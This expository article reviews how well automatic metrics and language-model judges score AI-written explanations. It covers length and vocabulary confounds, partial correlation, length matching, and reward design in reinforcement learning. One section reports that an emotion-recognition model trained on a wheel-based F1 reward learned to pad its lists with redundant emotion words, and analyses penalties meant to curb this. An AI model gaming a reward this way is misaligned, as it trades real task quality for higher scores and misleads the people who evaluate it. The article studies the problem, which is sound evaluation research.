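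The researchers' own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. Yet volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time. The human score may be somewhat too low because Reddit users can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, but that cannot explain why a repeated question scored higher than real answers.

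Newer similarity scores, such as BERTScore and BLEURT, agreed with experts about as often as ROUGE did. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to choose between two answers to the same question. The expert's choice scored higher on ROUGE in 58% of 109 pairs, on BERTScore in 57% and on BLEURT in 62%. Experts who judged the same pair agreed 80% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched the experts in 68% of a slightly larger set of pairs. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so ROUGE and BERTScore may be no better than guessing, and choosing the longer answer may be no better than using the scores. Length may also have matched the experts' choices partly because longer answers were more complete, and experts often gave completeness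 as a reason for their choice.

### Picking the odd one out

A low correlation with quality ratings can have two causes. The score may fail to detect that two texts express the same ideas, or a good explanation may express different ideas from the reference answer. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) test only for the first cause. They ask an expert which of three texts about the same source differs most in content, then check whether automatic measures identify the same text.

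They used two kinds of text from education, both averaging about 140 words.

- **Notes on mathematics lessons.** Eleven teachers and two language models (two outputs each) wrote notes on what students understood in four lesson transcripts. Ten other mathematics educators made 640 odd-one-out choices, judging by the underlying ideas.
- **Feedback on essays.** Thirty-two teachers and four language models commented on 18 student essays. Seven English teachers made 458 choices, judging by what each comment asked the student to change.

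The instructions told the experts to ignore style, tone and length.

This forced choice tests content better than a rating does. People use rating scales differently, so one person's 0.7 may be another's 0.5, but a generous judge and a strict one can still pick the same odd text. All three texts concern the same lesson or essay, so recognising the topic isn't enough to identify the odd one. The choice also depends only on differences between similarities, so it doesn't matter that embedding models differ in their typical cosines. However, the experts must choose even when all three texts are equally different, and their choice doesn't show how large the difference is or which text is best.

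Most automatic measures produce a similarity for each pair of texts, so Nam and colleagues convert these into odds. Their formula simplifies to

P(A is the odd one) = s(B,C) / [s(A,B) + s(A,C) + s(B,C)],

where s is the similarity. They compare these odds, p, with the shares of experts who chose each text, q, using the Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)). It is 0 for identical odds and 1 when the two have nothing in common.

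The conversion can make an embedding model that is right every time score barely better than one that gives each text equal odds. Suppose B and C have a cosine of 0.90, and A has a cosine of 0.80 with each of them. By cosine, A is clearly the odd one out, but the formula gives it odds of only 0.36, against 0.32 for each of the others. If the experts all chose A, the distance would be 0.63, compared with 0.65 for equal odds.

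Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in an earlier version of the study, released under the same main title. They score each pair of texts by how often the experts passed over both and chose the third. They then compute the rank correlation between these scores and the automatic similarities, so only the order of the similarities matters. The table combines results from both versions. LDA and BERTopic are programs that sort the content of texts into topics.

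| Measure | Distance, lesson notes (lower is better) | Distance, essay feedback | Rank correlation, lesson notes (higher is better) | Rank correlation, essay feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds for each text | 0.650 | 0.493 | – | – |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Embedding cosine (GPT2-XL) | 0.653 | 0.481 | −0.06 | 0.42 |
| Topics (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Topics (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
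| GPT-4.1 choosing the odd one | 0.541 | 0.374 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Experts' own choices, resampled | – | – | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The embeddings failed on the lesson notes, where none of the 16 models that Nam and colleagues tried had a rank correlation above 0.2. The distances understate what the embeddings detected on the essay feedback, where one small model, MiniLM-L6, had a correlation of 0.49. The effects of post-processing the embeddings also suggest that the distance partly measures how far apart a model's similarities are. One method improved the distances on the essay feedback, to 0.415 for the best model, but according to the earlier version, post-processing lowered the rank correlations there.

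GPT-4.1 did best in every column, and Claude Sonnet 4 performed similarly. Unlike with a cosine, a prompt can specify what kind of content matters and tell the model to ignore length and style. On lesson notes that the experts had found easy to compare, GPT-4.1 matched their choice a little over 70% of the time. On the hard ones, the paper reports both 35% and 44%, compared with 33% for guessing. Nam and colleagues recommend using GPT-4.1 to sort texts for human review, not to replace the experts.

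GPT-4.1 also did better with the forced choice. When Nam and colleagues asked it to score each pair's similarity instead, its distance rose from 0.541 to 0.624 on the lesson notes and from 0.374 to 0.452 on the feedback. The conversion formula could explain some of this increase, but direct scores also had lower rank correlations in the earlier version, at 0.56 on both kinds of text.

The closest evidence on inflation is a small test by Nam and colleagues, who rewrote two lesson notes in a more formal style while keeping the content the same. The similarity between the notes rose by 17% to 82% across five embedding models. It rose by 5% for GPT-4.1 and fell by 2% for Claude Sonnet 4. The test used only one pair, chosen because the embedding models had given it a low similarity, which makes any rise look large in percentage terms. The rewriting also added the phrase "to the power of" to both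 notes, so shared vocabulary may explain the rise as well as formality does. Either way, the embedding models' scores rose even though the notes were no closer in content.

### Ranking systems instead of single texts

Researchers still use similarity scores despite such results because the scores are cheap and repeatable. Xu and colleagues paid $845 for 260 expert judgments, and each question took an expert 15 to 30 minutes. A program can score thousands of answers in that time, and anyone who reruns it on the same texts gets the same numbers. Even Kayser and colleagues used a blend of BERTScore and word-overlap scores to choose their models' training settings, because human ratings would have cost too much.

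Defenders of similarity scores can also argue that most users want to know which of two systems is better, and that errors on single texts average out. Suppose, hypothetically, that a score has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, and that system A's explanations are on average 0.2 standard deviations better than system B's. The expected gap in average score is then 0.06 standard deviations. With 1,000 explanations from each system, the standard error of that gap is about 0.045, and A gets the higher average score about 91% of the time. With 10,000 from each, A almost always does.

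This works only if the errors are unrelated to the system. If B writes longer texts and the extra length raises its score by 0.06 standard deviations, the gap disappears, and scoring more texts will not restore it. This may have happened on ELI5, where Krishna and colleagues had the top system on the public leaderboard and suspected that length was one reason. Its answers averaged 187 words, compared with 59 for sample answers from a demonstration of a rival type of model. Cutting their system's answers short lowered its ROUGE-L.

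For short explanations, the evidence on system rankings is mixed. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied systems that decide whether one sentence follows from another and explain why. Crowdworkers rated explanations from seven systems, whose BLEU scores ranged from 18.8 to 29.0. The lowest- and highest-scoring systems did not differ significantly in any human rating. Two other comparisons showed a significant difference in how often people judged the explanations correct, and in both the preferred system had the higher BLEU score (27.1 against 19.7). Schuff and colleagues discarded 31% of the responses as too hasty, and the human-written explanations ranked in the lower half on every question. Because the ratings were this noisy, the lack of a significant difference between the lowest- and highest-scoring systems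 is weak evidence that they were equally good.

A ranking should also stay the same when a different but equally qualified person writes the reference answers. *References Matter* tests this for summaries. It picks one human summary at random for each document, ranks the systems by their average scores, and repeats this 100 times. It then compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

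| Score | SummEval (100 documents, 20 systems) | GUMSum (48 documents, 4 systems) | DUC2004 (489 documents, 4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A τ of 0.38 means that 31% of system pairs swap order when the references change. For BERTScore on SummEval, the figure is about 10%. The GUMSum column is less reliable because four systems make only six pairs, and their BERTScores all fall within a quarter of a point. *References Matter* suggests that the rankings on DUC2004 are stable because its summaries are very short. DUC2004 also has five to ten times as many documents as the other datasets, so averaging over more documents may also help.

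A score can be stable without being valid. Ranking systems by word count alone would give a τ of 1, because the ranking would not depend on the references. Scores also have to agree with human judgments. On SummEval, they agreed better for whole systems than for single summaries, but with only one or a few references, many of the system-level correlations were still weak to moderate.

### What more references can and cannot fix

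Using several references per question reduces the influence of any one writer's word choice. In *References Matter*, rankings generally became more stable as references were added. When only each summary's best match counted, ROUGE needed five to ten references on SummEval to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. Adding references also increased agreement with human ratings of individual summaries, but only on SummEval, where the rated summaries came from systems built before large language models. On GUMSum, where they came from recent language models, extra references made no difference or slightly reduced agreement.

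Adding more reference answers does not stop padding from raising scores. ELI5 has about twelve human answers per question and counts only the best match, yet an answer that repeats the question five times still scores higher than a real system's. With BLEU, more references can even make padding more effective, because a phrase gets credit if it appears in any of them. Each new reference therefore raises the chance that a guess will match. A correct point that appears in none of the references still gets no credit.

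The references may also be no better than the texts scored against them. For GUMSum, three graduate students each read nine summaries of every document, five by people and four by language models, and picked the best. An even split would give each summary 11% of the picks. Claude 3.5's summaries got 17%, and the human ones got 9% each on average. A system whose summaries became more similar to those references would not necessarily be improving, even with more references of the same quality.

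## What length and vocabulary predict by themselves

In the study by Xu and colleagues, picking the longer answer matched the experts' choices at least as well as the similarity scores did. This rule is a surface-only baseline, one that grades answers using only their length, readability or variety of words. A scorer meant to measure content should match the experts' choices better than such a baseline does.

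In one study of university marking, surface features of the text predicted language models' marks much better than human marks. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three language models re-mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. They measured 33 features of each text, mostly linguistic ones plus word count, and condensed them into six components. On the 608 assignments in the test set, these components and the name of the university accounted for 11.1% of the variance in human marks and 38.5% of the variance in the models' averaged marks, equivalent to correlations of about 0.33 and 0.62. Averaging the three models' marks removes some noise and so exaggerates the gap, but the figure for each model alone was still at least 32%.

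### Explanations of program code

Essay marks depend on the quality of the writing as well as the content. Two studies of programming students address the narrower question of whether an explanation is correct. People wrote the explanations being graded in these studies, so the results apply to AI-written ones only by analogy.

In the first study, *Evaluating Correctness of Student Code Explanations*, Lekshmi-Narayanan and Brusilovsky (2024) used students' explanations of single lines in four Java programs. Annotators had labelled each explanation correct or incorrect. The researchers kept the one-sentence explanations and paired each with up to two expert explanations of the same line, which gave 1,234 pairs with a correct student explanation and 70 with an incorrect one.

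They plotted four surface features: the number of words, the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the Gunning Fog readability score, and vocabulary. Correct and incorrect explanations overlapped on all four. They only inspected the plots and did not train a classifier, so there is no accuracy to report. The test of length was also weak because they left out every explanation of more than one sentence, which removed much of the variation.

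The same study measured similarity to the experts' explanations. The last column below, calculated from the study's means and standard deviations, estimates how often a random correct explanation would outscore a random incorrect one. The estimate assumes that the scores follow bell curves, which they do only roughly.

| Score | Incorrect: mean (SD) | Correct: mean (SD) | Correct one scores higher |
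|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.305 (0.114) | 0.361 (0.140) | 62% |
| BERTScore | 0.874 (0.028) | 0.894 (0.024) | 71% |
| METEOR | 0.140 (0.091) | 0.283 (0.170) | 77% |

Lekshmi-Narayanan and Brusilovsky conclude that similarity does not separate correct from incorrect explanations well either. They are right about using it as a pass mark, because a METEOR cutoff of 0.3 would reject most of the incorrect explanations but also more than half of the correct ones. For ranking explanations, however, the scores seem to carry some information that the surface features lacked. The percentages are rough because the 70 incorrect pairs may come from as few as 35 explanations.

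The second study compared similarity with grading by a language model. Lekshmi-Narayanan, Hassany and Brusilovsky (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Using LLMs for Automated Assessment of Student Self–Explanations*, started from 1,794 pairs with a correct student explanation and 60 with an incorrect one. To balance the two groups, they had a small language model write incorrect explanations until there were 1,794 of each. Three similarity methods compared each explanation with an expert's, using a pass mark tuned on separate data. They gave GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, the program and the explanation but no expert answer. They tested it with three prompts. One defined correctness as describing what the line does, another defined it as describing the line's role in solving the problem, and the third left it undefined.

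The reported accuracies of 0.96 for the best language-model prompts and 0.65 for the best similarity method come from different test sets, according to the study's counts. The study tested the similarity methods on all 1,794 incorrect explanations but GPT-3.5 on only 60, apparently the original student ones. A program that always answered "correct" would have been 97% accurate on GPT-3.5's set. Adding up the counts over the five test rounds gives a fairer comparison.

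| Method | Reported accuracy | Correct ones accepted | Incorrect ones rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTutor similarity | 0.60 | 92% | 26% | 59% |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 0.61 | 93% | 30% | 61% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.65 | 90% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5, correctness undefined | 0.96 | 99% | 2% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5, what the line does | 0.96 | 99% | 23% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5, role in the solution | 0.80 | 81% | 52% | 66% |

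When the prompt did not define correctness, GPT-3.5 caught one incorrect explanation out of 60. The prompt with the lowest reported accuracy had the highest average of the two rates, but it did only slightly better than the embeddings. This comparison is rough, because a student's mistake may be harder to spot than one a model made up on request.

In the balanced set, students wrote all the correct explanations and a language model wrote nearly all the incorrect ones. A program might therefore separate correct from incorrect explanations by length or word choice alone, without any information about Java. The comparison does not include a baseline of this kind, which would have been useful.

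### Explanations of model predictions

The most direct demonstration for AI-written explanations comes from Cedro and Martens (2026), *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*. They trained classifiers on six tabular datasets, covering criminal risk, credit, stroke, diabetes, football and student performance. For 30 cases from each dataset, they used a standard method called SHAP to compute how much each input had pushed the prediction up or down. Seven text generators, two that filled in templates and five that prompted GPT-4.1, then turned those numbers into explanations.

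Cedro and Martens also wrote a short paragraph that explains nothing, which includes the sentence "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". They compared this paragraph with a real explanation of a credit decision on several common measures. One of these, perplexity, measures how poorly a language model predicts the words, so lower values mean more predictable text.

| Measure | Empty paragraph | Real explanation |
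|---|---|---|
| Distinct word pairs / all word pairs | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Distinct words / all words | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Verbs / all words | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Connectives / all words | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Perplexity | 17.4 | 15.1 |

The empty paragraph scores higher on word pairs, verbs and connectives such as "therefore". This one constructed text shows that these measures can rise even when a text explains nothing, but not how often that happens in practice.

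As a remedy, Cedro and Martens propose seven measures of how much a text reads like a connected story. The first is the relative rise in perplexity after shuffling the sentences. The real explanation's perplexity went from 15.10 to 22.89, a relative rise of 0.52, compared with 0.40 for a list-like description of the same decision. The second measure is D²/ln(perplexity), where D is the share of distinct word pairs. The other five have the form r/X², where r measures how quickly perplexity falls as the sentences accumulate (lower is faster), and X is the share of distinct word pairs, distinct words, verbs, connectives or cause-and-effect phrases. For these five, lower scores are better.

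Six of the seven formulas still contain a count that the empty paragraph can inflate. On the second measure, the published figures give 0.94²/ln(17.37) = 0.31 for the empty paragraph and 0.92²/ln(15.10) = 0.31 for the real explanation, so the measure does not distinguish between them. The verb-based measure would rank the empty paragraph above the real explanation unless the empty paragraph's r were above 0.50. The real explanation's r is 0.15.

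Across the six datasets, the new measures generally separated templates from free-form text, and more consistently than the old ones. Part of that consistency is an artefact of how Cedro and Martens ranked two generators that write only one sentence. Six of the seven measures are undefined for a single sentence, and they ranked both generators last on those six. The scores also use no reference answer, and the study included no human ratings, so the results concern style.

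None of the formulas compares the explanation with the SHAP values, either. In one printed example, the credit amount and the applicant's age pushed the prediction in opposite directions, and the model predicted good credit. One GPT-4.1 generator described both factors as raising the risk and the applicant as more likely to have bad credit.

### Why length and variety are hard to separate

In its one loss on vocabulary, the empty paragraph has a ratio of distinct words to all words of 0.58, against 0.64 for the real explanation. This gap understates the difference, because the empty paragraph is only a little over half as long and short texts tend to have higher ratios.

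Longer texts have to reuse more of their words, as the rambling answer about the seasons did. Heaps' law, a common approximation, says that a text of n words has K·nᵇ distinct words, where K and b are constants and b is below 1. The ratio of distinct words to total words is then K·nᵇ⁻¹, which falls as n rises. If b is 0.5, a text four times as long has twice as many distinct words and half the ratio.

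Other measures of variety rise with length. Modi Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed what 203 business students said or typed in 957 debates with an AI opponent. Their measures included entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is word i's share of the text. If a text uses m different words equally often, its entropy is log m, so longer texts can reach higher values because they can contain more different words. In these debates, entropy correlated with word count at 0.801.

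Two of the debates show how much the choice of measure matters. One student typed 384 words with a ratio of distinct words to all words of 0.40, and another spoke 762 words with a ratio of 0.28. (The count of distinct words leaves out common ones such as "the".) The second student seems much more repetitive by the ratio but is more varied by the plain count, because the ratios imply about 154 distinct words for the first student and 213 for the second. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) lists several indices that reduce the effect of length, including the root ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the square root of the total number of words. The root ratios are nearly equal, at about 7.8 for the first student and 7.7 for the second.

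Differences in length can also reverse a finding. Students who spoke had entropy 0.262 higher than students who typed, but they also used 263 more words on average. Adjusted for word count, their entropy was 0.042 lower.

Length also affects what people appear to prefer in AI-written text. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 127,092 votes from a French government website where users see two anonymous AI answers and pick the better one. A higher ratio of distinct words went with 26.3% lower odds of winning per standard deviation. But when they averaged the ratio across a sliding window of 50 words, a higher value went with 16.8% higher odds. The windowed ratio is the better guide to variety because it was almost unrelated to length (a rank correlation of 0.05). The researchers still avoid calling it vocabulary richness, because precise technical terms would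 raise it too.

### Taking length out of the comparison

Residualisation is the usual statistical remedy. One fits a straight line that predicts the score from length, subtracts the prediction from the score, and does the same for the human ratings. The correlation between the two sets of remainders, called the partial correlation, shows whether scores and ratings still agree after the linear effect of length is removed. Here is an example with four invented explanations.

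| Explanation | Words | Score | Rating | Score predicted from length | Rating predicted from length | Score left over | Rating left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 2.0 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| B | 100 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 3.0 | −0.05 | −0.6 |
| C | 150 | 0.55 | 4.6 | 0.60 | 4.0 | −0.05 | +0.6 |
| D | 200 | 0.75 | 4.8 | 0.70 | 5.0 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

The raw correlation between score and rating is 0.85. Multiplying the remainders row by row and adding the products gives 0.01 + 0.03 − 0.03 − 0.01 = 0, so the partial correlation is zero. In this example, the score contains no information about the ratings beyond what the word count provides.

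Similarity scores usually retain some association with human grades after controlling for length. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, reports word-overlap scores for 45 solutions to German law problems that people had graded without knowing who wrote them. The scores' correlations with the grades were 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE and 0.72 for METEOR, and controlling for length weakened the association but did not remove it. Similarity of sentence embeddings had a correlation of only 0.32 before any such control. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) sets out the same procedure for language-model judges and reports the raw correlation, the partial correlation and the difference between them. Reporting all three seems sensible for any scorer.

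The first of two technical mistakes is adjusting only one side for length. Modi Jain and Wang got their difference of −0.042 by removing the effect of length from entropy alone. When they controlled for word count in the regression, which in effect adjusts both sides, the difference was −0.105. They treat the two results as equivalent in substance. Both are negative, but the first is less than half the size of the second.

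A second mistake is to correct for length with a straight line, which assumes that extra length matters equally for short and long answers. In the French votes, a standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. A single line fitted to both groups would correct too little for length among the short answers and too much among the long ones.

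Length matching compares only texts of similar length, so it doesn't need a fitted line. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, studied how language models choose between human and AI-written summaries. Because longer texts could inflate ROUGE and BLEU scores and also sway the models' choices, they kept only articles whose human summary had between 95 and 105 words, and asked the AI summarisers for about 100. Matching also removes the disagreement between two measures of vocabulary, because at a fixed length the number of distinct words and the ratio of distinct words to total words always rank texts in the same order.

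Filtering by length left 286 of the 2,000 articles in one collection and 276 of the 2,000 in the other, about 14% of each. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings hold only for summaries of that length. They filtered only the human summaries, so the match also depends on how well the models followed the length instruction. Even with lengths matched, most of the judges preferred AI-written summaries, especially those that shared few words with the human ones, so a large difference in length is unlikely to be the reason.

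### When a better explanation is longer

Both methods treat length as a nuisance, even when an explanation is longer because it covers more. In the invented table, the score may have rewarded length alone. Equally, explanations C and D may have covered more points, which the raters valued and the score reflected. The partial correlation is zero in both cases, so it does not distinguish a useless score from one that measures completeness.

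There is some evidence that length often reflects substance. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) finds that people tended to rate longer GPT-4 explanations as more readable, and suggests that the added detail is why. In the regressions by Corsi and colleagues, the component for length and density of information was the strongest predictor of both the university lecturers' marks and the machine marks.

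Zilinskas and colleagues tried to test whether adjustment brings a ranking closer to the truth. They adjusted their ranking of 116 AI models for formatting, length and language together, which moved 36 of the models by ten places or more. They then compared the original and adjusted rankings with benchmarks that do not depend on votes. On the broadest benchmark, which had 38 models in common with the ranking, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.635 after the adjustment. The adjusted ranking also agreed less with five of the six narrower benchmarks. Some of these comparisons use as few as ten models, and the benchmarks measure ability rather than the quality of an answer to a member of the public. Still, if the adjustment had mainly removed bias, it would probably have improved the agreement at least somewhat.

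Longer answers can score higher because they are more complete. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 open exam questions and then grade one another against a marking scheme. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but configurations that wrote longer answers overall did not score higher. A plausible reading is that incomplete answers are short, so length goes with completeness within a question, while being wordy everywhere gains nothing. If so, adjusting these scores for length would have removed real differences between answers to correct a bias that did not exist. Penalizing length during training carries the same risk.

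A more useful test is whether a grader relies on a surface feature more than competent people do. Corsi and colleagues found a clear example in sentence complexity. A one-unit increase in that component was associated with a rise of 0.34 points in the machine marks and 0.01 in the human marks. For length, the rises were 0.84 and 0.98. The machine marks were less spread out, so their 0.84-point rise is probably larger relative to that spread, but lecturers and models clearly both preferred longer essays. This test uses the human marks as the standard, and lecturers may also overvalue length.

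The cleanest design holds quality constant and varies length, as Zhang and colleagues did with translations. Their two annotators agreed that the translations were equal in quality for all but 92 of the 1,851 pairs that had passed automatic checks. Such pairs are easier to make for translations than for explanations, because the source text determines what both translations have to convey. Nothing comparable determines what an explanation should include, so annotators would first have to agree on which details are worth the extra words.

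## Emotion recognition rewarded for naming more words

Most of the texts discussed so far came from people or from models that weren't trained on the score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same input, a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, 2025) trained a model to list the emotions of one person in a short video with sound and subtitles, using no fixed vocabulary. The reward was the similarity score between the list and a set of reference labels. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further and reported that the trained model tended to produce long lists full of redundant emotion words.

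These outputs are short descriptions without sentences to pad or arguments to repeat. The scorer also ignores exact duplicates, so a longer list can score higher only by adding different words. This case therefore isolates the effect of vocabulary better than a long explanation would.

### How the score groups words

The scorer should give credit for "furious" when the label is "angry". It uses emotion wheels, which are diagrams with a few basic emotions at the centre and finer shades of each towards the rim. The program treats the output and the reference labels in the same way:

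1. It reduces each word to a base form, so "happier" and "happiness" become "happy".
2. It replaces synonyms with one common word, so "joyful" also becomes "happy".
3. It replaces each word with the basic emotion at the centre of its part of the wheel, and drops duplicates.

This leaves two sets of basic emotions, from which the program computes precision, recall and F1. Researchers don't agree on a single emotion wheel, so the program repeats the calculation with five and averages the results.

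The example below uses an invented wheel, on which the reference labels "angry, anxious, disappointed" become anger, fear and sadness.

| Output | Words | Basic emotions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| angry, anxious | 2 | anger, fear | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| angry, furious, irritated, annoyed, resentful, anxious, worried, nervous | 8 | anger, fear | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| the same eight and "lonely" | 9 | anger, fear, sadness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
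| the same eight and "proud" | 9 | anger, fear, joy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The six additional words in the second row don't lower the F1 score, because each belongs to a basic emotion already on the list. The ninth word raises F1 by 0.20 if it matches and lowers it by 0.13 if it doesn't. Adding it raises the expected F1 when the chance of a match is above 0.4, which is half the current F1, as in the toy model.

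Lian and colleagues explain the long lists in much the same way. They write that synonyms leave the score unchanged, while more words make a match more likely. A perfect synonym can't match anything new, but using five emotion wheels probably blurs the distinction between synonyms and new guesses. Two similar words may share a basic emotion on four wheels and have different ones on the fifth, so adding the second word leaves the score unchanged on four wheels but counts as a new guess on the fifth.

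MER-UniBench, a collection of nine emotion datasets, includes four in which each clip has one correct basic emotion. It scores these four by hit rate, the share of clips for which the correct emotion appears anywhere in the model's list. Hit rate is a form of recall, so adding words to the list cannot lower it. In *MER-R1*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored the same baseline model on these four datasets and got 72.40 by hit rate but 55.93 by F1. The two figures imply a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of the basic emotions the model named were wrong.

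The wheel-based F1 is still in official use. *MER 2026* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition challenge that uses it for the final ranking in its open-vocabulary track.

### Scores with and without a penalty

Lian and colleagues first trained their model on 31,327 clips with mostly automatic labels, then applied reinforcement learning to 1,000 clips with human labels. For each of these clips the model produced four outputs, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. The test set had 532 other clips.

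The test score was 62.52 before reinforcement learning. Lian's first version scored 66.35, and a later version that listed emotions without writing out reasoning scored 68.39. Some of the second gain may come from naming more emotions. In a similar model, Han and colleagues found that direct answers covered more basic emotions and had higher recall, while answers given after reasoning had higher precision.

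To shorten the lists, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that depends on the number of emotion words in the output, a, and in the reference, r. The factor is 1 when a is no greater than r. For longer outputs they tried three versions:

P₁ = 1/(a − r + 1)

P₂ = r/a

P₃ = log r / log a

With three reference words and nine predicted ones, P₁ is 1/(6 + 1), or 1/7. The test scores below are comparable because they exclude the penalty.

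| Penalty in training | Factor for 3 reference words and 9 predicted | Test score, one run | Mean of three runs (SD) | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | – | Yes |
| P₃ | 1/2 | 68.05 | 68.00 (0.10) | No |
| P₂ | 1/3 | 67.79 | 68.05 (0.33) | No |
| P₁ | 1/7 | 67.60 | 67.74 (0.15) | No |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, and the score fell by only 0.3 to 0.8 points. Reinforcement learning had raised it by 5.9 points, so the surplus words contributed at most about a seventh of the gain. The smallest of these drops could be chance, given how much the repeated runs varied. The gaming therefore changed the outputs much more than the score, likely because most of the surplus words neither raised nor lowered the score, so training did not remove them. Someone who looked only at the scores would still choose the model with the redundant lists.

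Lian and colleagues prefer P₂ and P₃ because P₁ caused what they call "reward degradation". They record only whether lists were overlong, so their comparison doesn't show how many words the penalties removed.

The penalty may not have fully stopped the model from naming too many emotions. On sentiment analysis in MER-UniBench, which only requires telling positive from negative, the model trained with P₃ averaged 83.0, compared with 84.2 for the model without reinforcement learning. Lian and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the model listing nuanced emotions when "positive" or "negative" would be enough.

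On the four basic-emotion datasets, the average hit rate rose from 68.4 to 78.9. Han and colleagues report a rise of the same size for their own method, from 72.40 to 82.90, but F1 on the same datasets rose by only 3.65 points. Much of such a gain can evidently come from naming more emotions.

Han and colleagues change the reward itself. They argue that F1 lets a model trade precision for recall or the reverse, and that whichever varies more among the sampled outputs drives training. They therefore standardise precision and recall separately within each group of outputs and add the results. In training, recall rose to about 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the baseline, while precision stayed near 0.65 for both. This reward still does not penalise extra synonyms, because precision and recall both count basic emotions, not words. In one example from the paper, the trained model answers "angry,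 frustrated, anxious, stressed" where the reference has only "angry, dissatisfied".

### What the reference's length stands for

A penalty tied to the reference's length makes sense only if the reference contains the right number of words. In the human-labelled clips, that number depends on the labelling procedure. Four experts labelled each clip in two rounds, and a label was kept only if at least two of them chose it in the second round. If one expert saw relief in a face and the other three did not, "relieved" is missing from the reference, and a model that names it is counted as giving one word too many.

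Suppose the reference has three words, each for a different basic emotion, and an output names all three plus a fourth that is correct but missing from the reference. The table compares this output's reward with the rewards for shorter correct answers.

| Output | F1 | Reward with P₁ | Reward with P₂ | Reward with P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three emotions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
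| Two of the three | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three and a fourth true one | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The fourth emotion lowers F1 by 0.14. P₁ then halves the result, so the four-emotion answer scores lower than one that names a single emotion. With P₂ and P₃, it still scores lower than an answer that omits one of the three reference emotions. Three synonyms for the same emotion incur no penalty, because the list is no longer than the reference.

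Lian and colleagues describe P₃ as the loosest penalty, but this holds only for references of three or more words. If the reference has one word, log r is 0, and P₃ gives no reward to any longer list, even one that includes the right word. P₁ and P₂ both give a two-word list a factor of 1/2. With two reference words and three predicted words, P₃ is 0.63 and P₂ is 0.67.

A metric could also penalize redundancy without using the reference's length, with a clipping rule like BLEU's. Each basic emotion in the reference would count as matched only once, and precision would be the number of matches divided by the number of words in the output. The eight-word list in the first example would then have a precision of 2/8, and the answer with the fourth true emotion would keep its F1 of 0.86. However, a reference with several words for one emotion would no longer get a perfect score when compared with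 itself.

### A ratio penalty without a cap

*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HyDRA, a March 2026 system that uses a ratio penalty. The model proposes two accounts of the person's situation, compares them with the evidence in the clip, and then lists emotions. Its main reward is the wheel-based F1 multiplied by r/a, which is 1/3 for three reference words and nine predicted ones, the same as P₂.

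Unlike P₂, the printed formula has no cap at 1, so a list shorter than the reference would earn a bonus. Suppose the reference's r words cover n basic emotions, and each of the output's a words correctly names a different one. F1 is then 2a/(n + a), and multiplying by r/a gives

reward = 2r/(n + a),

which falls with every added word even though every word is right. If six reference words cover four basic emotions, one correct word earns 2.4, two earn 2.0, four earn 1.5, and an exact copy of the reference earns 1.0.

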